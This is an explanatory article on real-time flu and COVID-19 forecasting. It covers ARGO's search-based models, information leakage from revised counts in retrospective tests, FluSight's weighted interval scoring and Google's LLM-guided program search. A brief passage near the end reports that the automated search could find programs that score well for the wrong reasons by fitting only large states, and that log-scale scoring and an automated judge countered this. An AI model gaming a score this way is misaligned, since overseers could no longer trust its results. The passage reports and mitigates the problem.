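Yang and colleagues handle such changes by refitting the model every week, which helped ARGO recover from the 2012–13 surge in searches. A refit can correct an error only after the official count has revealed it, and the speed of the correction depends on how much old data stays in the fit.

Suppose a model predicts flu from one search term, and the two have moved one for one for 104 weeks. Then Google changes its sampling, and search volumes double while flu stays the same. The first estimate is 100% too high. If the model weights the latest 104 weeks equally, its estimate is still 86% too high after four new counts and 20% too high after a year. ARGO would do better because it can shift weight to past counts and other terms, but it has to estimate those new weights from the same 104 weeks of data.

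The decay weights in the admissions model make the correction much faster. In the same example with daily data and a weight of 0.8 per day, the estimate is 6% too high after seven new counts. For forecasts 14 days ahead, the correction starts two weeks later.

Refitting works less well when the change is temporary. Suppose a news story doubles the searches for a week, after which they return to normal. By then, the decay-weighted model has cut the term's coefficient almost in half, so its next estimate is 47% too low. A model fitted to a longer period would have barely changed its coefficient and would be nearly right again. No single window length suits both a lasting change at Google and a week of news coverage. When search volumes jump, a forecaster often cannot tell right away which is happening.

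Refitting changes only the weights of search terms already on the list. Yang and colleagues kept the same terms after 2010 to allow a direct comparison with Google Flu Trends, and suggested updating them more often. The admissions model used its 2020 list throughout 2021. That list contains no variant names, so when people began to search for "omicron" in November 2021, the model had no input that measured those searches.

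## Tests in real time

Forecasters working during an epidemic have incomplete counts, which have usually been corrected by the time models are tested afterwards. Testing on the corrected counts can change which model looks best, so the most reliable evidence comes from forecasts submitted before the outcome was known. The next most reliable comes from rerunning the models on the data as first published.

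### What a corrected count gives away

Suppose a state's hospitals admitted 400 flu patients two weeks ago and 500 last week. Some hospitals reported late, so the published figure for last week was only 440 on the forecast date. This week's true number will be 610. A simple growth model assumes that admissions will rise this week by the same percentage as last week.

| | Corrected figures | First-published figures |
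|---|---|---|
| Last week's admissions | 500 | 440 |
| Growth from the week before | 25% | 10% |
| Growth model's forecast | 625 | 484 |
| Growth model's miss | 15 | 126 |
| Persistence baseline's miss | 110 | 170 |

The growth model's error is 14% of the persistence baseline's when both use the corrected figures, but 74% when both use the figures available at the time of the forecast. Late reports lower both the growth model's starting level and its estimated growth. A test is even more misleading if only one model gets the corrected figures. A growth model run later with the corrected figures would miss by 15, while a persistence forecast submitted live would miss by 170.

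A Google study, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), introduced Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), in which a large language model writes programs and a search procedure keeps refining the ones that score best. Among other tasks, ERA forecast COVID-19 admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, up to three weeks ahead. Its forecasts had an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 25.9, 11% below the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble. But the comparison was flawed because Google's model ran afterwards on corrected counts, whereas the hub's teams had submitted their forecasts live.

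Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the 1,430 combinations of place and week by how much the latest available count later changed. The table gives Google's score divided by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means Google's model did better.

| Later change in the latest count | Share of cases | Google's score relative to the ensemble's |
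|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The ensemble and Google's model scored equally where the count barely changed. The nine cases with the largest changes account for a fifth of the total difference in score, and in them the ensemble averaged 189 against 88 for Google's model. Forecasts dated 28 December 2024 account for 28% of the total difference, which fits with holiday-season counts being especially prone to revision.

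Bracher and Funk conclude that the corrected data explain nearly all of the gain. They sorted existing forecasts and did not rerun Google's model on the old figures, so a small real advantage could remain. Weeks with little revision may also be quiet weeks in small states, when most models score alike. Still, the corrected data seem the best explanation for the lead, since it disappeared just where they gave no extra information. ARGO's lead over the hub ensemble in 2021 came from the same kind of unequal comparison.

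ARGO and AR7 both ran on corrected counts when ARGO outperformed AR7. A rerun on first-published data might widen ARGO's lead, because AR7 uses only past counts, while ARGO can also use searches, which matter most when the latest count is incomplete. It might also narrow the lead, because ARGO has more coefficients that a faulty count can disturb.

In 2015, Yang and colleagues reran ARGO for flu using the CDC's reports as they stood each week, and its accuracy hardly changed. Late reports tend to have little effect on national ILI because it is a percentage of visits. Suppose the clinics that report on time record 1,000 visits, 30 of them for ILI, and late clinics add 200 visits, 6 of them for ILI. The share is 3% before and after, but a count of ILI patients would rise from 30 to 36. Hospital admissions are counts, so the 2015 result is weak evidence of how accurate the admissions model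 would be with unrevised data.

The size of revisions also varies by year. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 94% of updates to state admissions figures changed the count by fewer than 10 in the first season, and 83% did in the second. A change of that size is minor in Texas but can be large in Vermont relative to its smaller count.

Forecasters can also estimate the missing reports before they forecast. A German forecasting hub did this in 2024–25 because all its indicators could later be revised. Schienle (2026) reports in *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* that the corrected estimates were convincing overall, but that some models' estimates were too high in early January because of the Christmas break. Most of the forecasting models beat simple benchmarks, but many predicted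 the epidemic's turning point too early, for example in late January instead of mid-February.

### Outside signals on first-published data

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) designed a test using data as first published. They used Delphi's COVIDcast database, whose "as of" feature (also mentioned in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*) returns a series as it stood on a chosen past date, so they could fit each model to the data a forecaster would have seen that day.

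They forecast new COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days, for 306 US hospital referral regions. These are groups of counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. The forecasts looked 7 to 21 days ahead, and the team made them for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. With an outside signal included, the model is

$$Q_\tau\left(Y_{\ell,t+a}\right) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\,Y_{\ell,t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\,X_{\ell,t-7j}$$

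$Y_{\ell,t}$ is the case rate in region $\ell$ on day $t$, $a$ is the number of days ahead and $X$ is the outside signal. The model uses the current value of each series and the values from one and two weeks earlier. The benchmark is the same model without the last sum, so comparing the two shows how much the signal improves the forecast, if at all.

$Q_\tau$ is a quantile, the value that the outcome should fall below with probability $\tau$. The team fitted seven quantiles, from 0.025 to 0.975, which give a median and three ranges. Quantile regression fits each one using a penalty that differs for outcomes above and below the forecast. For $\tau = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 for an outcome 10 above the forecast and 1 for an outcome 10 below it, so minimizing the total penalty puts the forecast above about nine in ten outcomes.

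McDonald and colleagues trained on only the latest 21 days but pooled all 306 regions, which gave 6,426 training examples for at most seven coefficients. ARGO's admissions model has far less data relative to its number of coefficients, with only nine effective days per state. Adding a lasso penalty, which ARGO needs, did not generally improve the forecasts from the pooled data.

The study tested five signals, one at a time. Three came from medical insurance claims and measured the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms or confirmed COVID-19. The fourth came from a survey on Facebook and estimated how many people knew somebody nearby who was ill. The last was the volume of Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

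All the models beat the persistence baseline of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, by about 20% at best in average WIS and by about 10% at the longest horizons. The benchmark without outside signals was already competitive with many of the hub's top entries. Two of the claims signals reduced the benchmark's errors most at short horizons, and the survey reduced them most at long horizons. Searches gave a smaller but decent gain. McDonald and colleagues describe the gains as consistent but modest, and the gains generally shrank as the horizon grew.

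An extra input can sometimes improve a forecast just by stabilizing the model's fit. To rule this out, the team replaced each signal with random values drawn from its own history and reran the analysis. The fake signals gave essentially no improvement, so the real ones contained information about future cases. Wang and colleagues' removal test on hospital admissions did not include this check.

Only the Google search signal beat the benchmark on average when cases were rising, which is when planners most need help. The team counted cases as rising if they grew by at least 25% a week, falling if they dropped by more than 20%, and flat otherwise. Most signals helped more when cases were flat or falling, and some made forecasts worse when cases rose.

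McDonald and colleagues then repeated the tests on finished data. Scores improved by up to 10%, as much as the models' whole advantage over persistence at the longest horizons. The ranking of the signals also changed. One of the claims signals, a measure of visits for COVID-like illness, easily beat the benchmark on finished data and matched the best signals. On first-published data it performed about the same as the benchmark, because its latest values changed so much as later claims came in.

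The result for searches is less realistic than the others. Google only began publishing this series in September 2020, and through the rest of the year it was always at least a week behind. McDonald and colleagues treated the delay as avoidable and used the final search values with no delay. A forecaster in 2020 would have had searches at least a week older than those in the test, which matters a lot for a forecast seven days ahead. Missing data had the opposite effect and made searches look less useful. Google withheld values where there were too few searches, so on average only 105 of the 306 regions had any, and the team filled the rest with zeros. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

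The gains from outside signals were also less clear when the team forecast whole states instead of smaller regions. State case counts are less noisy, so past counts alone predict them better and outside signals can add less. ARGO's admissions model works at the state level, so a good benchmark will probably be hard to beat.

The study forecast cases because the team expected these signals to follow cases more closely than hospital demand. Searches that lead positive tests by a few days should lead admissions by longer, but only if cases lead admissions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that trends in cases were only marginally ahead of trends in hospitalisations in California and Massachusetts, and that adding case counts to a model of past hospitalisations did not consistently improve forecasts. Wang and colleagues also saw no obvious lag between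 cases and hospitalisations.

### How FluSight scores its entries

FluSight teams submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known, so they can't use data that was corrected later. Each week during the flu season, they predict the number of confirmed flu admissions for every state, Washington DC and the country. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) shows state predictions for the current week and the next two. In earlier seasons, forecasts extended four weeks ahead. The CDC uses the ensemble of the teams' forecasts in its own public forecasts.

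Teams submit ranges as well as a central estimate, and the CDC grades them with the WIS. For a forecast with median $m$ and $K$ intervals, the score is

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{2K+1}\left(|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\alpha_k\,(u_k-l_k) + 2\,d_k\right]\right)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, and $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the lower and upper ends of interval $k$. The chance that the outcome falls outside the interval is $\alpha_k$, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. $d_k$ is how far outside the interval the outcome fell, or zero if it fell inside. The table shows the scores of four invented forecasts for the same state. All have a median of 400, and the outcome is 450.

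| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible range | 360–440 | 300–520 | 24.2 |
| Very wide range | 300–500 | 200–600 | 34.0 |
| Very narrow range | 390–410 | 380–420 | 40.4 |
| Single number | – | – | 50.0 |

All four forecasts have the same absolute error, 50, but the best score is less than half the worst. The WIS of a forecast without a range equals its absolute error. GH-Flusight, an entry in the 2021–22 season, came close to this. Its 95% intervals contained only 13% of outcomes, and its WIS of 30.9 was almost as high as its mean absolute error of 31.9. The Los Alamos entry had a larger mean absolute error, 36.1, but a lower WIS, 28.7, because its ranges reflected the uncertainty better. ARGO's admissions forecasts are single numbers, so they would need ranges to compete.

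The baseline also forecasts a range, so an entry with a relative WIS below 1 has beaten a probabilistic forecast, though a crude one. The baseline's 95% intervals contained 83% of outcomes in 2021–22 and 74% in 2022–23.

### Three seasons of live results

The CDC's ensemble was among the six models that beat the baseline in 2021–22 and the 12 that did in 2022–23. The table shows the relative WIS of some entries and how often their 95% intervals contained the outcome.

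| Model | Relative WIS, 2021–22 | Relative WIS, 2022–23 | Coverage, 2021–22 | Coverage, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-TimeSeries | 0.74 | 0.67 | 90% | 87% |
| FluSight ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 | 86% | 81% |
| PSI-DICE | 0.83 | 0.70 | 82% | 80% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | 1.02 | 0.61 | 63% | 78% |
| GT-FluFNP | 1.03 | 0.81 | 69% | 75% |
| MIGHTE-Nsemble | – | 0.73 | – | 82% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 74% |

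Part of the improvement probably came from the baseline doing worse. In 2022–23, national admissions climbed sharply to 26,600 a week in early December and then fell just as fast. The persistence baseline does badly when admissions change that quickly, and its absolute WIS rose from 17 to 68. Teams also had another year of data by then. The evaluation can't separate the two effects.

Only CMU-TimeSeries, the Delphi group's entry, beat the ensemble in both seasons. A basic quantile autoregression, the same type of model as McDonald and colleagues' benchmark, was among the models that did at least as well as the baseline. Good use of past counts was therefore enough to do well in a live contest.

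Models' ranks can change a lot from one season to the next. The MOBS-GLEAM simulation was slightly worse than the baseline in the first season and had the best relative WIS in the second. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* likewise found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models usually did better than simulations and machine learning when the target was ILI, but not consistently since the target changed to hospital admissions. Ensembles performed better overall.

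In 2025–26, 34 teams submitted 53 models, and the CDC scored the 39 that had made at least 75% of the possible forecasts. The CDC's ensemble came seventh and was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction. Earlier counts only required models to beat the baseline overall, so 12 of 39 does not mean that the field got worse. In 2022–23, the ensemble matched or beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, which no single team's model did.

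The ensemble still forecast poorly when the epidemic changed direction. Admissions began to rise in mid-November 2025 and peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December. The national ensemble's 50% and 95% intervals both missed the late December rise and the mid-January fall. The same thing had happened in the 2022–23 season. In its worst week, the 95% intervals for one week ahead contained the outcome in only 29% of cases, and coverage for four weeks ahead fell as low as 15%.

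Early warning from searches would be most useful in these weeks. But a contest ranks whole models, which differ in their equations, their training data and how carefully their forecast ranges were set. To measure what searches add, a team would have to submit the same model with and without search data in the same weeks.

### The groups behind ARGO

Both of ARGO's main research groups now compete in FluSight. Shihao Yang works at Georgia Tech, and the CDC's February 2026 forecast charts include two Georgia Tech ensembles, ensemble_prob and ensemble_stat (CDC, 2026). It is not clear from the names which models each one combines.

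Yang (2026) describes two lines of work in *Infectious Disease Forecasting with Digital Data Streams*, the announcement of a talk in May. They are the ARGO family and time-series forecasting with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Yang planned to compare the two using lessons from the group's participation in FluSight.

It is not established that either Georgia Tech entry uses search data, so neither entry's rank can yet count as evidence for or against using searches. The statistical ensemble could plausibly include an ARGO model. The older Georgia Tech entry in the table, GT-FluFNP, is probably unrelated to ARGO, since its name suggests functional neural processes, a neural-network method.

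Mauricio Santillana, a co-developer of ARGO, leads the group that enters the MIGHTE models. MIGHTE-Nsemble ranked fourth of 18 by relative WIS in 2022–23. The CDC's charts for February 2026 include it and a second model, MIGHTE-Joint.

In its published explanation, the group attributes its early results to past data. To lengthen the short record of flu admissions, the group learned how a state's ILI relates to its admissions in the weeks when both existed, then used older ILI records to estimate admissions for ten earlier seasons. This artificially extended history changed ARIMA models from worse than persistence to better than it.

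It is unclear whether the MIGHTE entries also use searches. The FluSight evaluation classifies MIGHTE-Nsemble as an ensemble with statistical and machine-learning parts, which may or may not use them. Santillana and Yang have a reason to try their search-cleaning method in real time, because it improved flu admissions forecasts in retrospective tests. But the one gain that the group has explained came from ILI records.

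### What scores well now

Flusion, the University of Massachusetts team's model, came first in FluSight in 2023–24 and was still competing in February 2026. It solves the same problem of a short record in another way. It trains on three series at once:

- confirmed flu admissions, the series that FluSight scores;
- hospitalisation rates from FluSurv-NET, which has a longer history;
- ILI+, which multiplies the ILI share of doctor visits by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for flu.

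ILI+ excludes much of the illness that flu did not cause. If 5% of visits are for ILI and 20% of tests are positive for flu, ILI+ is 1%. If another virus then pushes ILI up to 6% and the share of positive tests drops to 15%, ILI+ falls to 0.9%.

Flusion's main component is gradient boosting, which builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs describe the time of year and recent levels and trends. It trains on all the states together, so it can use a wave in one state to learn the shape of waves in another. The rest of the ensemble is an autoregressive model trained only on the admissions series. In the team's tests of which parts mattered, most of the performance came from training the boosted trees jointly on several series and many places. Flusion does not use Google searches.

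ARGO's admissions model adds outside inputs to a single state's short record, while Flusion adds more examples of past epidemics. McDonald and colleagues' pooled model and the MIGHTE group's extended history take the same approach as Flusion, and all three did well on data that a live forecaster would have had. A forecaster could in principle add search data to such a model, and the larger training set would make it easier to tell useful search terms from coincidental ones.

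Google's model ranked first in 2025–26. Shamsi (2026) announced the result in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* on the day the CDC published its evaluation. The model came from a revised version of ERA, the system whose 2024–25 results Bracher and Funk had criticised. This time the forecasts were live, so later corrections to the data cannot explain the result. Bracher and Funk find the result convincing and report that the model ranked first for flu, COVID-19 and RSV. They see no conflict with their earlier finding, because Google had changed the method substantially and a model's ranking can vary a lot between seasons.

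Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe how the system works in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system scores it on past data. The system then generates and scores variations of promising programs, which creates a branching tree of candidates. The "search" in the title is through these programs, not Google queries. The earlier version picked a single best model, while the new one combines several models of different types into an ensemble.

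With automatic scoring, the system may find programs that score well for the wrong reasons. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented this. This is probably because a few large states dominate a score based on plain counts, so a program can do well by fitting only those states. A separate automated judge also checked whether each program followed the scientific theory it was supposed to implement. The system also coped with RSV, although it had little past data to learn from.

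It is not clear what data the winning models use besides past admissions. Martinson and colleagues attribute the result to the automated writing and selection of models and do not credit search data, although the models' maker owns the world's largest collection of search queries.
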